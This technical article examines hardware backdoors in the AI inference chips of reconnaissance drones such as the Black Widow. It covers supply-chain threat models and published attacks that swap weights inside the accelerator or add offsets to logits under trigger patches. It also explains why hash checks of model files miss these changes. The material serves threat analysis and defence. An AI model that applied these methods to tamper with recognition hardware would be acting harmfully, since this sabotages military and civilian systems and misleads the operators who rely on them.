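# Hardware backdoors in the AI chips of military reconnaissance drones: threat models, effects and detection

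## The inference chip aboard a reconnaissance drone

Many small military reconnaissance drones now use a neural network to recognise vehicles and people in their own video. The network runs on an inference accelerator, which is a chip, or part of one, designed to run trained neural networks quickly and at low power. A hardware backdoor is a malicious change to the chip's circuit that lets an attacker control its results. Under conditions the attacker chooses, the drone might label a truck as a car or miss it entirely, even though the network and the software around it are unchanged. Most of what researchers know about such backdoors comes from laboratory demonstrations on image classifiers (networks that give a whole picture one label), not from drones in service.

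One example is the Black Widow, a drone made by Teal Drones that weighs just under two kilograms and won the US Army's Short Range Reconnaissance competition. Teal's parent company, Red Cat (2026), lists the drone as having a Qualcomm RB5 processor, a camera for visible light and heat, and recognition software from the camera maker Teledyne FLIR.

### From the camera to the operator's screen

A frame starts as raw numbers from the sensor, which for a thermal camera are 16-bit readings. Image-processing software reduces these to the 256 shades of an 8-bit picture, removes noise and steadies the image against the drone's motion. *Beyond Embedded AI*, an undated vendor paper from Teledyne FLIR, warns that a contrast setting that looks good to a person may give the network a worse input, because the setting changes the numbers the network works on.

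Next the software shrinks and pads the frame to the size that the network accepts. This takes little time, about 0.5 ms per frame in the flight tests of *FlyPose* (2026), which ran a person detector and a pose estimator aboard a quadcopter. But shrinking the frame removes detail. *SDG-Track* (2025) tested detectors that looked for other drones, running them on a Jetson Orin Nano, one of NVIDIA's small computing modules. The detectors processed fewer than 7 frames per second at full 1080p resolution. Shrinking the frames to 640 × 640 pixels raised the speed to 50 frames per second, but the small targets disappeared.

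The accelerator then runs the detector, a network that locates and classifies objects. For each object it outputs a rectangle, a confidence score and a class label. *End-to-End Real-Time Drone-Based Person Detection Framework Using Deep Learning* (2026) gives the rectangle as the coordinates of its top-left and bottom-right corners, and discards every detection whose class is not "pedestrian". *An FPGA-based Object Detection Accelerator Architecture with Multi-channel Parallel Computation*, by Ao, Yang and colleagues, describes how tiny-YOLOv4, a small detector, calculates the score. The software divides the image into a grid, and for each cell the network computes candidate boxes, a confidence for each box and a probability for each class. The final score is the confidence multiplied by the class probability, so a box with confidence 0.9 and a truck probability of 0.8 scores 0.72 as a truck.

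One truck usually produces several overlapping boxes. A clean-up step, non-maximum suppression, keeps the box with the highest score, deletes the others that overlap it by more than a set limit, and repeats the procedure with whatever boxes remain. Overlap here means the area that two boxes share, divided by the area that they cover together. If a second box on the same truck scores 0.65, and the overlap is 0.8 against a limit of 0.5, the second box goes. (Some newer detectors do without this step.)

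The earlier stages process each frame separately. The tracker links the boxes from one frame to the next, so the operator sees one moving truck instead of thirty new trucks a second. According to Teledyne FLIR's *Prism AI*, the product page for the software on the Black Widow, the software's tracker reduces false detections and keeps following a target through frames in which the detector finds nothing. A wrong label in a single frame therefore may not reach the operator. *Project SCOUT* (2026), which covers an interceptor drone rather than a reconnaissance drone, describes a similar filter that screens out momentary anomalies after detection. In the last step of its chain, the software publishes a detection message for the rest of the drone to use.

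A reconnaissance drone also sends its results to people. The Vector AI, a winged drone that takes off vertically, can share its detections and tracks through ATAK, the Android Tactical Assault Kit that soldiers carry, according to Quantum Systems' *Vector AI* (2025). The onboard processing is fast. *FlyPose* took about 20 ms from receiving a frame to finishing its pose estimate, including 13 ms for detection, while a camera at 25 frames per second delivers a frame every 40 ms.

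### Why the recognition runs on board

A computer on the ground could do the same work, but the video would often reach it late or degraded. The Black Widow records 4K video but sends 1080p to the ground, roughly a quarter of the pixels, and compression for the radio link removes more detail. According to the vendor summary in Military Aerospace's *AI Detection, Target Tracking, and Computational Imaging on Embedded Processors* (2024), processing at the sensor removes problems including delay and compression artifacts.

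Red Cat puts the delay of the drone's ground station at under 250 ms. At its top speed of 18 metres per second, the drone can cover 4.5 metres in 250 ms. Teledyne FLIR's largest recognition model takes 33 ms on the QRB5165, the Qualcomm chip in the RB5.

Jamming is another reason to run the AI on the drone. The Black Widow's radio switches frequencies to resist electronic warfare, and the drone can also fly a mission with its radios off, which leaves a ground computer with no video to process. Skydio's X10D, a competing drone, needs no internet connection for its AI functions, according to the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*. Most of this evidence comes from manufacturers and shows what they designed for more than how often links fail in the field. Defence Industry Europe's *Quantum Systems deploys “Receptor AI” in Ukraine for the first time* reports wartime use of an upgrade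 kit with a Jetson Orin chip and automated object recognition on Vector drones in Ukraine, but it cites electronic warfare as a problem for navigation, not for video.

Onboard processing matters for tampering because no second computer analyzes the same video when the link is down.

### Which chips do the work

An ordinary processor (CPU) can run a detector, but far too slowly. *Real-time Object Detection and Associated Hardware Accelerators Targeting Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a review, cites a case in which one small detector needed 2,783 ms and 6.33 joules per image on a CPU, compared with 36 ms and 1.04 joules on a neural processing unit.

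A neural processing unit (NPU) is a block of circuitry designed almost entirely for neural network arithmetic. Qualcomm's version grew out of a digital signal processor, so documents on the RB5 often call it a DSP. NVIDIA's Jetson modules rely mainly on a graphics processor (GPU), which has many small cores working in parallel and is easier to program but uses more power. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuit is set by a configuration file that engineers load after manufacture. Ao and colleagues ran their detector on one at 2.4 watts, with the heavy layers in the programmable circuit and the rest on a CPU in the same chip. An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) has a circuit that is permanently fixed at the factory. Teledyne FLIR, which has a commercial interest because it sells analytics software, acknowledges that FPGAs and ASICs can draw the least power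 but objects that outside suppliers' analytics software does not run on them.

Real drones combine these processors. The QRB5165 is a system on chip, with CPU cores, a GPU and the DSP on one piece of silicon. Teledyne FLIR runs its large detectors on the DSP, most of its image clean-up on the GPU, and stabilisation and one of its trackers on the CPU. If the Black Widow divides the work the same way, a single chip handles almost every step between the sensor and the radio. Skydio lists a Jetson Orin and a QRB5165 for the X10D. The Vector AI carries two Jetson Orin modules. The review also describes an experimental drone that uses an FPGA for sensors and flight stabilisation and a Jetson for vision. The Jetson's GPU reads the FPGA's memory directly.

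The Black Widow and its rival, the X10D, depend on the same commercial chip, so a flaw in the chip's design would be in both aircraft. The U.S. Army's *Army Awards Skydio Inc. Contract for Tranche 2 Short-Range Reconnaissance Systems* (2025) describes X10D purchases for units down to the platoon, under the same programme that selected the Black Widow. The *Directory* records an order for more than 2,500 X10Ds in March 2026.

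### Weights, logits and quantization

A neural network is mostly multiplication and addition. Each layer multiplies its input numbers by weights, which are numbers fixed during training, and adds up the products. The weights, also called parameters, determine what the network computes. An accelerator is essentially a large array of circuits that do this arithmetic, with memory to supply the numbers. The weights rarely all fit on the chip, so it fetches them in blocks from external memory, along with pieces of the image.

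At the end the network has one raw score for each class, the logit. The class with the highest logit becomes the label. Take a detector with three classes, and suppose that for one box it computes

truck 4.0, car 3.2, person 0.4.

The label is "truck". A common way to turn logits $z_i$ into probabilities is the softmax function,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

which gives 0.68 for truck, 0.30 for car and 0.02 for person. Now add 1.0 to the car logit and touch nothing else. Car stands at 4.2, its probability is 0.54 against 0.44 for truck, and the label is "car". Any addition above 0.8, the gap between the two leading logits, would have done it. Many detectors compute a separate probability for each class instead of using softmax, but the order of the classes still follows the order of the logits, so the example carries over.

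Quantization means storing a network's numbers in fewer bits. Developers generally train with 32-bit floating-point numbers and then convert to 8-bit integers, which need a quarter of the memory and much simpler circuits. (On Qualcomm's accelerator some such conversion is compulsory; it accepts 4-, 8- and 16-bit integers or 16-bit floating point.) In the simplest scheme the developer picks a step size $s$ and stores each number $z$ as the integer

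$$q = \mathrm{round}(z / s).$$

With a step of 0.05, the three logits become the integers 80, 64 and 8. Raising the second from 64 to 84 is the same change as before, and the label flips in the same way. Changing one bit would also be enough, because 64 is 01000000 in binary and setting its third digit to one gives 01100000, which is 96 and therefore more than 80.

Rounding also introduces small errors, here up to half a step, or 0.025, for each number. These errors accumulate from layer to layer, so a quantized network gives slightly different answers from the original even on a sound chip. The file that runs on the drone also differs from the one training produced, because developers typically export the trained network to a common format, quantize it, and compile it for one particular processor. *Project SCOUT* used NVIDIA's TensorRT, which builds a binary matched to the Jetson. Anyone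 checking whether a chip computes correctly therefore first has to choose which version of the network to use as the reference.

### What a hardware Trojan is

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuit. It normally has a trigger, which is the condition that activates it, and a payload, which is what it does once active. *TrojanLoC* (2025) sorts payloads by effect into changes of function, leaks of information, denial of service and loss of performance. On a drone's accelerator, the trigger might be a pattern in the image or a count of processed frames, and the payload might be a change to a logit, as in the example above. That would be a change of function. "Hardware backdoor" here means a Trojan that, like this one, gives the attacker control over results.

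Attackers design triggers to activate rarely, so that ordinary testing does not set them off. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) lists rare values, delays and rare input sequences among the typical trigger conditions. In its taxonomy, the trigger and the payload can each be digital or analog.

A backdoored model or a software implant could also put the same wrong label on the operator's screen. A backdoored model has the malicious behaviour in its weights, usually because someone interfered with the training, so it would give the same wrong label on an untampered chip. A software implant sits in the operating system, the drivers or the program that passes frames to the accelerator, and a clean reinstallation will generally remove it. A Trojan in a fixed circuit survives both a new model and a reinstallation, although a payload closely fitted to the old model may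 no longer have the intended effect. Removing the Trojan requires replacing the chip with an untampered one.

Common security features do not rule out a hardware backdoor. Skydio lists secure boot and signed, verified updates for the X10D. These features check that the software is what Skydio released, but they do not examine the circuit that runs it.

An FPGA's circuit comes from a file, so a malicious change to that file is a Trojan in the sense used here. But loading a clean file removes it, much as with software.

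An accidental fault can look the most like a Trojan because it also occurs in the chip's hardware. A manufacturing defect or a stray particle can flip the same bit that turned 64 into 96. But a defect's location is random, and nobody chose the input that triggers it. This difference is clear in theory but much harder for a technician to see from a single wrong label.

### How the chip reaches the drone

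Many companies handle a chip, or its design, before it flies. Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a white paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, point out that no standard set of stages exists, and use eight, from the first concept of a chip to the end of its life. For a drone it makes sense to follow the hardware further, onto the board and into the aircraft:

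1. IP core: a supplier licenses a ready-made circuit design to the chip designer, who combines it with other designs in one chip.
2. Design tools: engineers use specialised software to turn their description of the circuit into a layout of transistors and wires.
3. Foundry: a factory, usually one that belongs to another company, makes the chip from that layout.
4. Packaging and test: a plant encloses the bare chip in a housing with electrical contacts, and testers check that it works to specification.
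5. Board assembly: a manufacturer solders the chip onto a circuit board together with memory and other parts.
6. Drone integration: the drone maker installs the board in the aircraft and loads the software and the network's weights.
7. Maintenance: technicians replace parts and install updates for as long as the drone is in service.

Parts of this supply chain are public for the Black Widow. Qualcomm supplies the chip, specifically the QRB5165N variant. Lantronix, an American electronics company, sells it on a 54 by 45 mm module with 8 GB of memory, and announced in August 2025 that Teal had selected the module for production (Lantronix, 2025). The trade magazine Uncrewed Systems lists another firm, NEOTech, as the drone's electronics manufacturer. The early stages are harder to trace, since neither Red Cat's product sheet nor Lantronix's customer story about the drone names the foundry,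 the packaging plant or the suppliers of the chip's IP cores.

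## Who could tamper with the chip, and at which stage

An attacker who tampers with a chip early in its production can reach many devices but usually cannot tell which of them will end up in a reconnaissance drone. Later in the process, the attacker knows the drone but can reach only a few chips. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which advises American military programmes on chip security, uses the word "targetability" for an attacker's ability to direct an attack at a specific device, for a specific effect, at a specific time. In *DoD Microelectronics* (2022), the agency weighs targetability and the value of the effect against the access, technology, and investment of money, labour and time that the attack requires.

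### What an attacker can change at each stage

*Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues) names four parties who could alter a chip's design files before the chip is made: its designer, the supplier of an IP core, someone who intercepts the files between companies, and the manufacturer. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2023), a guide to protecting FPGAs in the most critical systems, lists ten threats, some of which arise at later stages, such as malicious counterfeits, tampering during assembly and a swapped configuration file. The agency published a separate catalogue for ASICs in August 2026, with 18 categories of threat, according to *NSA Issues New Guidance to Address ASIC Security Threats* (Jamison, 2026).

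The table follows the drone's supply chain from IP core to maintenance, with shipping added. The last column gives the golden reference, which is a design, chip or computation that inspectors trust to be untampered and compare others against. The entries on knowledge, numbers and references are inferred from what a company at each stage normally handles.

| Stage | What an attacker there can change | What the attacker knows about later use | Chips affected | Trusted reference that remains |
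|---|---|---|---|---|
| IP core | The circuit description of the accelerator or another block | The type of chip, but not the drone or its network | Every chip that contains the core, possibly from several chip companies | None for the core itself, only its written specification |
| Chip design and design tools | Any part of the circuit, or its translation into a layout | The intended market, rarely the final users | Every chip of that design | If the tool is at fault, the designer's original description; if the designer is, none |
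| Foundry | The layout, just before or during manufacture | The complete circuit and the customer's name, but not the network | Every chip of that design, or selected batches | The layout files that the designer sent |
| Packaging and test | Which bare chip goes into the housing; the test results | The customer and the size of the order | Batches | Layout files; chips packaged elsewhere |
| Shipping and distribution | Whole chips or boards, by substitution | The delivery address, which may be a distributor's | One shipment | Chips of the same type bought by another route |
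| Board assembly | Which chip goes on the board; additional parts | The buyer of the board, sometimes the drone | A production run of boards | The board's design files; genuine chips |
| Drone integration | The board, any FPGA configuration, the software and the weights | The drone, its network and usually the military customer | One type of drone, or selected aircraft | Boards straight from the supplier; the developer's copy of the network |
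| Maintenance | Replacement parts and updates | The military unit, perhaps the mission | Individual drones | Untouched drones of the same type; the developer's files |

An inspector can look for changes made by the foundry by comparing the finished chip with the layout files the designer sent. This comparison is useless if the attacker is the designer or the IP supplier, because every genuine copy then contains the Trojan. Warnecke and colleagues add that formal verification, a mathematical proof that a circuit meets its specification, does not help either, since the malicious company would carry it out. They think the only remaining option is to reverse-engineer the circuit, which is difficult.

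An early attack also mostly affects devices that don't interest the attacker. If Qualcomm had sold a million QRB5165s (an invented figure), only about one in 400 would be in the some 2,500 X10Ds ordered, and the rest would give other customers far more chances to notice something odd. NSA calls an attack "blind" if it hits whole device families without targeting particular parts and is quite likely to be discovered.

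NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2024), which covers FPGAs at the lowest of its three assurance levels, does not count tampering with an entire chip family at the design stage as a threat. The agency seems to consider such tampering a remote danger for ordinary systems. The lowest level is for systems whose failure would meaningfully reduce American capability but leave essential operations available. That level seems to fit a small reconnaissance drone better than the higher ones do, although the military programme decides which level applies.

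These guides cover custom and configurable chips, but the Black Widow's processor is an ordinary commercial product. The 2022 guide announced companion volumes for commercial off-the-shelf parts. NSA's list of its reports, *DoD Microelectronics Guidance*, includes no such volumes, and its newest entries date from 25 August 2026.

### The chip usually exists before the network

An attacker who wants a Trojan to make a drone label trucks as cars has to know something about the network that does the labelling, such as which output stands for "car" or which weights matter for telling the two apart. But chip companies design accelerators to run any network. Warnecke and colleagues point out that the trained network usually does not exist yet when the accelerator is being built, and that the two often come from different companies. On the Black Widow, for example, Qualcomm supplies the chip and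 Teledyne FLIR the network. A Trojan in the accelerator can learn little about the network from the blocks of weights the accelerator fetches, because they come with no information about the network they belong to. Even drones that share a chip, such as the Black Widow and the X10D, may run different networks, since their makers choose and update their software separately.

Researchers have published at least three ways round this obstacle, each of which depends on a different assumption about the attacker.

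Warnecke and colleagues describe a hardware Trojan that the attacker completes after the chip is manufactured. The tampered accelerator leaves the factory with a circuit that can replace selected weights as they arrive, but without the replacement values. Once the chip is in use, the attacker obtains a copy of the network from a device, works out which few weights to change, and loads the new values into the chip. The Trojan then acts whenever the accelerator runs that network and stays dormant for all others. The researchers tested the attack on a traffic-sign recogniser running on a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx, now part of AMD.

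This attack requires access twice, first to the chip before or during manufacture and then to the device in the field. Warnecke and colleagues suggest that, for a car, an attacker could gain the second access during a routine inspection, through a break-in, over a remote connection, or by infiltrating the company that deploys the neural network. Different people can carry out the two steps without knowing the details of each other's part.

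In *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025), a customer trains a network and sends it to a malicious hardware company for deployment on a specialised chip. The company alters the weights slightly so that a trigger in the image produces unusually high values at a few points inside the network, and it adds a circuit that detects these values and changes the logits. In another version, the customer downloads a network that the attacker has already altered and sends it to the malicious company.

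The attacker can see every weight and has a few ordinary images, which a hardware company might receive for calibration. Amgain and colleagues limit their claims to specialised accelerators for small devices, built as ASICs or on FPGAs, and exclude general-purpose GPUs and CPUs.

*FINN-Tro* (Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut, 2026) describes an attack that requires no copy of the network. FINN is an open-source tool that turns a quantized network into a circuit for an FPGA. The attacker, either a rogue employee on the development team or an outsider who controls part of the software FINN runs on, alters FINN so that it adds a Trojan to the circuit it generates. The Trojan sits in the last layer, which outputs the logits. It counts the images the network processes and, when the count reaches a set number, raises one logit, lowers one or swaps two.

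An attacker who knows less about the network has less control. Warnecke's attacker can choose the wrong label, the devices to affect and the pattern that triggers the error. The attacker in *FINN-Tro* can choose a count and the number of an output, but someone who has never seen the network does not know whether output 3 means "truck" or "person". At 25 frames per second, the counter reaches 30,000 after twenty minutes, whatever the camera is pointing at. Such a trigger might be enough to make a drone unreliable, but it is poorly suited to hiding a particular convoy. Ahmed and colleagues list triggers that depend on the input as future work.

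### What a model update does to the attack

A drone programme may replace its neural network because an opponent fields a new vehicle, the season changes, or developers train a better detector. All three attacks depend on what happens when it does.

Completely retraining the network would probably disable the Trojan of Warnecke and colleagues, because it looks for one particular network's weights and retraining changes them. Installing a new detector almost certainly would. The attacker would then need access to the drone again to load new values. A minor update might not break the attack, since Warnecke and colleagues aimed for a backdoor that survives small changes such as fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing network a little further on new data.

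Whether the attack in *HAMLOCK* still works after an update depends on who prepares the update. Its circuit reacts to alterations in the network's weights, so it does not react to a new network without them. If the malicious company also prepares every new version for the chip, it can alter each one. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, a review from Sandia National Laboratories in the US, identify this preparation as a weak point. They write that attackers can exploit the conversion of a full-precision network into a smaller version for an embedded device, as well as insecure updates once the device is in service.

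A drone maker that does the conversion itself does not have to send its network to the chip company. This arrangement is more likely for a commercial chip like the QRB5165, and under it the central assumption of *HAMLOCK* does not hold. The drone maker is still somewhat exposed if the conversion software comes from the chip company, because that software processes the whole network. Quantization changes the weights even without tampering, so an inspector cannot detect tampering just by comparing the files before and after conversion, and would have to repeat the conversion with tools from a different source.

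In the *FINN-Tro* attack, updating the network gives the attacker another chance to insert the Trojan. FINN builds the circuit around the network, so a new network generally requires another run of the compromised tool. The attack applies only to programmes that build FPGA circuits from their networks. The equivalent tool for the Black Widow's processor produces instructions instead of a circuit. A compromised version could still cause wrong labels, but it would do so through a software implant.

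### Getting back to the drone

Only the attack described by Warnecke and colleagues requires access to the device after it enters service, and a military drone is harder to reach than a car because it does not go to a public garage. Signed updates like the X10D's should stop a stranger from sending the drone new software, but they would not stop someone inside the company who can have an update signed.

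With the second access, copying the network is easier than loading the replacement weights, because the attacker needs only one drone, provided that the others run the same version. Small drones crash or get shot down, and opponents collect and examine the wreckage. Loading the replacement weights requires reaching every drone that is supposed to make the mistake, and a wreck gives no access to those still flying.

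Anyone who can load data into a drone's accelerator could probably alter its software or its network directly, without spending years working on a chip. According to Warnecke and colleagues, the advantage of a hardware backdoor is concealment. The network's file stays exactly as its developers released it, so a cryptographic check of the file finds nothing wrong. That could justify the extra effort for an attacker who expects the programme to check its files regularly, but it seems unlikely to do so for one who needs only a single bad flight.

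### Chips with an unknown destination

Sometimes even the company that sells a chip cannot say where it will end up. In 2026 the news outlet The Insider and a group of investigators called Nordsint traced a modem from a Gerbera, a Russian drone that had come down in Ukraine, to its manufacturer, the Chinese company Shenzhen Xingkai Technology. The modem connects drones in a mesh network, in which each aircraft can relay signals to the others. Focus' *Нова партія обладнання для ударних дронів*, a Ukrainian account of the investigation, notes that Gerberas were at first mainly decoys and later received warheads and cameras, and that Russia also uses them for reconnaissance.

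The modem contains an FPGA, which a Xingkai representative told the investigators was made by AMD. AMD said in a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Chinese-made mesh modems are giving Russian drones longer-range control over Ukraine* that "Xingkai Technology is not an AMD customer or authorized partner" and that it had sold Xingkai nothing. The only evidence that AMD made the chip is therefore Xingkai's claim. AMD's statement is equally consistent with a genuine chip obtained through a distributor or reseller and with a counterfeit.

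After Xingkai, the supply chain continued through the importer LT Global Forwarding. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Chinese companies sold 8 million worth of components to Russia* reports that this firm imported $1.9 million worth of Xingkai devices and antennas in 2023, probably mesh modules of the kind used in Gerberas. For the 2026 investigation, reporters posed as Russian military suppliers and ordered 500 modems for delivery to Alabuga, where Russia has a drone factory. Xingkai invoiced them for 19.5 million yuan, about $2.87 million. According to Focus, the reporters told the company outright that the modems were for military production, and its director did not object, but TechRadar says it is unclear whether Xingkai knew where its hardware was going.

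This FPGA helps to organise a radio network and does not recognise images, and the investigation was about exports, not tampering. The case still shows the difficulties an attacker at the start of the supply chain would face. Someone at AMD's foundry who wanted to sabotage Russian drones would have had no order from Russia, or even from Xingkai, to tamper with. They would have had to alter the whole chip family, including the chips in other customers' products, and hope that some of them reached Alabuga. Someone at Xingkai would have been far better placed, because Xingkai presumably supplies the FPGA's configuration file, and it at least knew about Alabuga.

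Recognition hardware can also reach the battlefield through suppliers that the chip's designer would be unlikely to expect. Nordsint's *Gone fishing* (2026) describes another undercover order, in which a fibre-optic cable company in Hangzhou agreed to supply 500 spools of fibre for attack drones, along with AI modules for tracking vehicles and infantry. The company made out the invoice to a Russian entity in Vladivostok.

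Warnecke's attacker is least affected by not knowing where a chip will end up, because the Trojan can be in every chip and the attacker can choose the targets later, at the loading step. Warnecke and colleagues suggest this for cars. A sale through a distributor usually rules out the attack in *HAMLOCK*, since the hardware company never receives the network. In *FINN-Tro* the chip is clean when it arrives, so its route makes no difference, and the victims are determined by who uses the tampered tool. A tampered public copy would affect anyone who downloaded it, while a tampered computer at one drone company would affect that company.

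Some supply chains are easier to trace than the one behind the Gerbera's modem. After Lantronix's public announcement about the Black Widow, anyone tampering with the company's processor modules would have had a good idea where some of them were going, even without inside information.

### A state, an insider and an interceptor

A state that controls a supplier has the widest choice of methods. NSA's 2022 guide classifies a foreign-owned company that services part of the supply chain as "a single available point of access", the easiest grade on its scale. It rates up to about six person-years of expert work as a minimal investment, up to 50 as the work of a large team, and anything beyond that as requiring national priority. A state has the resources for all three. More importantly, it can combine forms of access that no single company has, such as a supplier that builds the dormant Trojan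 and an intelligence service that later gets hold of the drones. Warnecke and colleagues consider their attack within reach of states and multinational corporations, and name military applications as a reason to take it seriously. However, the state risks its supplier's business, because customers who find one Trojan will suspect everything else the company sells.

A single insider can be enough to get a Trojan into a design. But an engineer at the chip designer normally has no access to the drone or its network, and a technician at the drone maker, who has both, cannot change the chip's design. The compromised tool in *FINN-Tro* best suits a lone insider because it requires only one point of access and no knowledge of the network. However, it gives the attacker only the crude control described above, and the insider's colleagues may notice the change in the tool's code. NSA grades insiders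 by clearance, counting one American without a security clearance as easy access and one with a clearance as difficult access.

By contrast, an attacker who intercepts shipments may know the buyer from the address on the parcel, and can limit the tampering to a few boards. If the chip is an ASIC, the attacker has to swap it for a tampered lookalike that somebody has already designed and manufactured, which brings back the cost of a foundry and the problem of the unknown network. Boards with an FPGA are easier to tamper with, because replacing the configuration file can be enough. NSA rates shipping methods approved for Secret or Top Secret equipment as a difficult point of access.

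An interceptor who relies on the address also needs the shipping documents to be accurate. Xingkai's modems entered Russia declared as antennas and remote-control equipment, according to customs records examined by The Insider, so an interceptor looking for drone electronics would have needed to know which shipments with those labels to open.

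## How a tampered chip changes a label

*Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (Clements and Lao, 2018) is an early account of how a chip could cause errors in the neural network that runs on it. It considers an attacker in the supply chain of a chip with a trained network built into it. The attacker knows the network's structure and every weight, but has none of the images that the developer used for training and testing. Clements and Lao expected such chips to end up in military equipment, and suggested that a government might press a foundry, or even a designer, to tamper with products meant for other countries.

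Their Trojan changes neurons, the small units in each layer that add up weighted inputs and pass on a single number, and leaves the weights alone. The attacker picks one image in advance. When the particular set of numbers that image produces appears inside the network, the altered circuit raises or lowers the outputs of a few chosen neurons. The later layers still compute correctly, but their inputs are wrong, so the network mislabels the image.

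Clements and Lao tried this on two standard collections of tiny pictures, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the ten kinds of object and animal in CIFAR-10, which include cars and trucks. In every setting, at least 95% of the chosen images got the wrong label, while all the test images kept the labels they had before. The size of the change depended on the goal. One layer of the digit network has 5,880 neurons. When the chosen image was an ordinary digit, an attacker who would accept any wrong label had to alter 0.03% of that layer on average, or about two neurons. An attacker who wanted one particular wrong label had to alter 0.39%, or about 23. (The paper's abstract gives the lower figure for the particular label, but its results don't bear that out.)

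Clements and Lao ran the attack only in software; they sketched possible circuits but did not build one. Their trigger is also hard to use against a drone. A single image works if the attacker can feed a file to the device, but a camera in flight will almost never record that image. Later researchers mostly solved this with a patch, a small pattern that can appear in many different pictures.

A tampered chip can also interfere with the network's input. *A Stealthy Hardware Trojan Exploiting the Architectural Vulnerability of Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) describes a circuit that, when a rare value occurs inside the network, replaces the next image with one of the attacker's. The network correctly labels the substituted image, and the circuit then goes back to passing on the real ones.

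Some Trojans only make the network less accurate. *Robust Stealthy High-Impact Malicious Hardware Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a preprint without peer review, reports that setting a small number of important weights to zero reduced accuracy by 26.7% on average, and that reversing their signs reduced it by 48.1%. *Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) describes a Trojan on an FPGA board that cut the accuracy of a playing-card recogniser from 85% to 25%, which is what guessing among the four suits would achieve. An operator would probably notice a drone performing that badly. An attacker who wants to hide one truck without affecting anything else needs finer control, and researchers have demonstrated two main ways to get it. One replaces weights inside the chip, and the other alters the network's final scores.

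### Replacing weights inside the chip

Warnecke and colleagues ran their tampered Xilinx accelerator on an FPGA board. One of the accelerator's circuits copies blocks of weights and image data from the memory it shares with the CPU into a buffer on the chip, and the rest of the accelerator computes from that buffer. The altered circuit checks each block's memory address. If the address is on a short stored list, the circuit writes the attacker's weights into the buffer instead of the genuine ones. The rest of the accelerator then works normally, but it runs a slightly different network.

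A few weights can be enough because of the way a network computes a logit. In the last layer, each logit is a sum of products,

$$z = \sum_j w_j h_j,$$

where the $h_j$ are the outputs of the neurons in the layer before and the $w_j$ are the weights. If the chip replaces one weight $w$ with $w'$, the logit changes by $(w' - w)h$. This is a big change only if the neuron's output $h$ is big.

In the earlier example, the logits are 4.0 for "truck" and 3.2 for "car". Suppose one neuron, whose weight for "car" is 0.1, outputs 0.2 for an ordinary picture but 6.0 when the attacker's patch is in view. (All these numbers are invented.) On an untampered chip, the patch raises the car logit to 3.78, so the label is still "truck". If a tampered chip replaces the weight with 0.9, the car logit for an ordinary picture is 3.36 and the label is still "truck". Adding the patch then raises the car logit to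 8.58, which changes the label to "car".

In their experiment, Warnecke and colleagues tried to make the network read a stop sign as a right-of-way sign. They used photographs of German traffic signs, scaled to 200 × 200 pixels, and a patch of 50 × 50 pixels, or 6.25% of the picture. Since the attacker in this scenario has no training data, they took 30 pictures of stop signs in their own city. When the chip replaced 30 weights, 78.15% of the pictures with the patch got the attacker's label. The paper describes these 30 weights as 0.069% of the parameters, which seems to refer to the last layer rather than the whole network. That layer has roughly 44,000 weights and is the only one the attack changes.

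Before quantization, replacing seven weights was enough for a 90% success rate. After quantization, the success rate levelled off at about 83%, even with 100 replaced weights. In one test by Warnecke and colleagues, the attack needed only two changed weights before quantization, but afterwards 43,739 weights differed from the original. A Trojan would need far more memory to replace that many, which ruled out this version of the attack. The number grew because the step size in their quantization scheme depends on the distance between the smallest and the largest weight. One unusually large weight therefore increases the step size for all the others, which then round to different integers.

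Patch size also affected how many weights had to be changed. With a patch covering 1% of the picture, the method that Warnecke and colleagues later used on the board needed 617 changed weights for 90% success, compared with seven for the 6.25% patch. The size of the network mattered less. In a face recogniser that tells 2,622 people apart, five changed weights were enough with a patch covering about 7% of the picture, though they tested this network only in software.

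The network labelled 97.43% of ordinary pictures correctly before quantization, 94.49% after it, and around 94% with the Trojan active. A tester who expects quantization to reduce accuracy somewhat would see little sign of tampering in these results. The Trojan made the accelerator's circuit 0.24% larger and added no clock cycles, so the tampered chip was as fast as the original.

Loading new weights after the chip has left the factory is the least tested part of the attack. In *Machine Learning Backdoors in Hardware* (2024), a statement from the Berlin research institute BIFOLD, co-author Konrad Rieck names this as one of the two main difficulties, along with fitting the backdoor into the limited space on the chip. In their experiment, Warnecke and colleagues loaded the weights by changing the FPGA's configuration file instead of building the separate loading mechanism that their design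 requires. An ASIC has no configuration file to change, so it would need that mechanism. The researchers expect the rest of the attack to work on ASICs, and point out that Google's AI chip, the TPU, has a similar structure.

### Why a check of the network's file finds nothing

A drone maker can protect the network's file with a cryptographic hash, a short number computed from every byte in the file. Changing even one weight changes the hash. The drone's computer can recompute the hash at every start and block takeoff if it doesn't match the developer's value.

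Checking a hash of the model file works well against someone who edits the file, but Warnecke and colleagues' attack leaves it unchanged. The hash covers the weights in storage or in the memory the accelerator shares with the CPU, where they are all genuine. The attack replaces weights only in the accelerator's own buffer, past the point where the hash is checked. A digital signature would miss the replacements for the same reason, and checking more often wouldn't help.

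The attack in *HAMLOCK* does change the network file, so a hash check is more likely to detect it. A customer who trained the network could notice that the hardware company had returned a different one. But quantizing and compiling the network also change the hash, so a mismatch doesn't prove tampering. If the customer downloaded a network that the attacker had already altered, a matching hash only confirms that the altered network arrived intact.

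### Changing the scores at the end

In *HAMLOCK*, which Amgain and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026, either one neuron or three neurons in different layers output high values when the patch is present. The added circuit reads a few bits of each output, enough to determine whether it is high. If all the outputs it reads are high, another circuit adds a large fixed amount to the logit of the attacker's class. In the truck example, adding 10 to the car logit would raise it from 3.2 to 13.2, well above the other logits, so the label would be "car".

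The network's high outputs are only a signal to the tampered chip. On an untampered chip, nothing reacts to them, and the patched truck is still labeled a truck.

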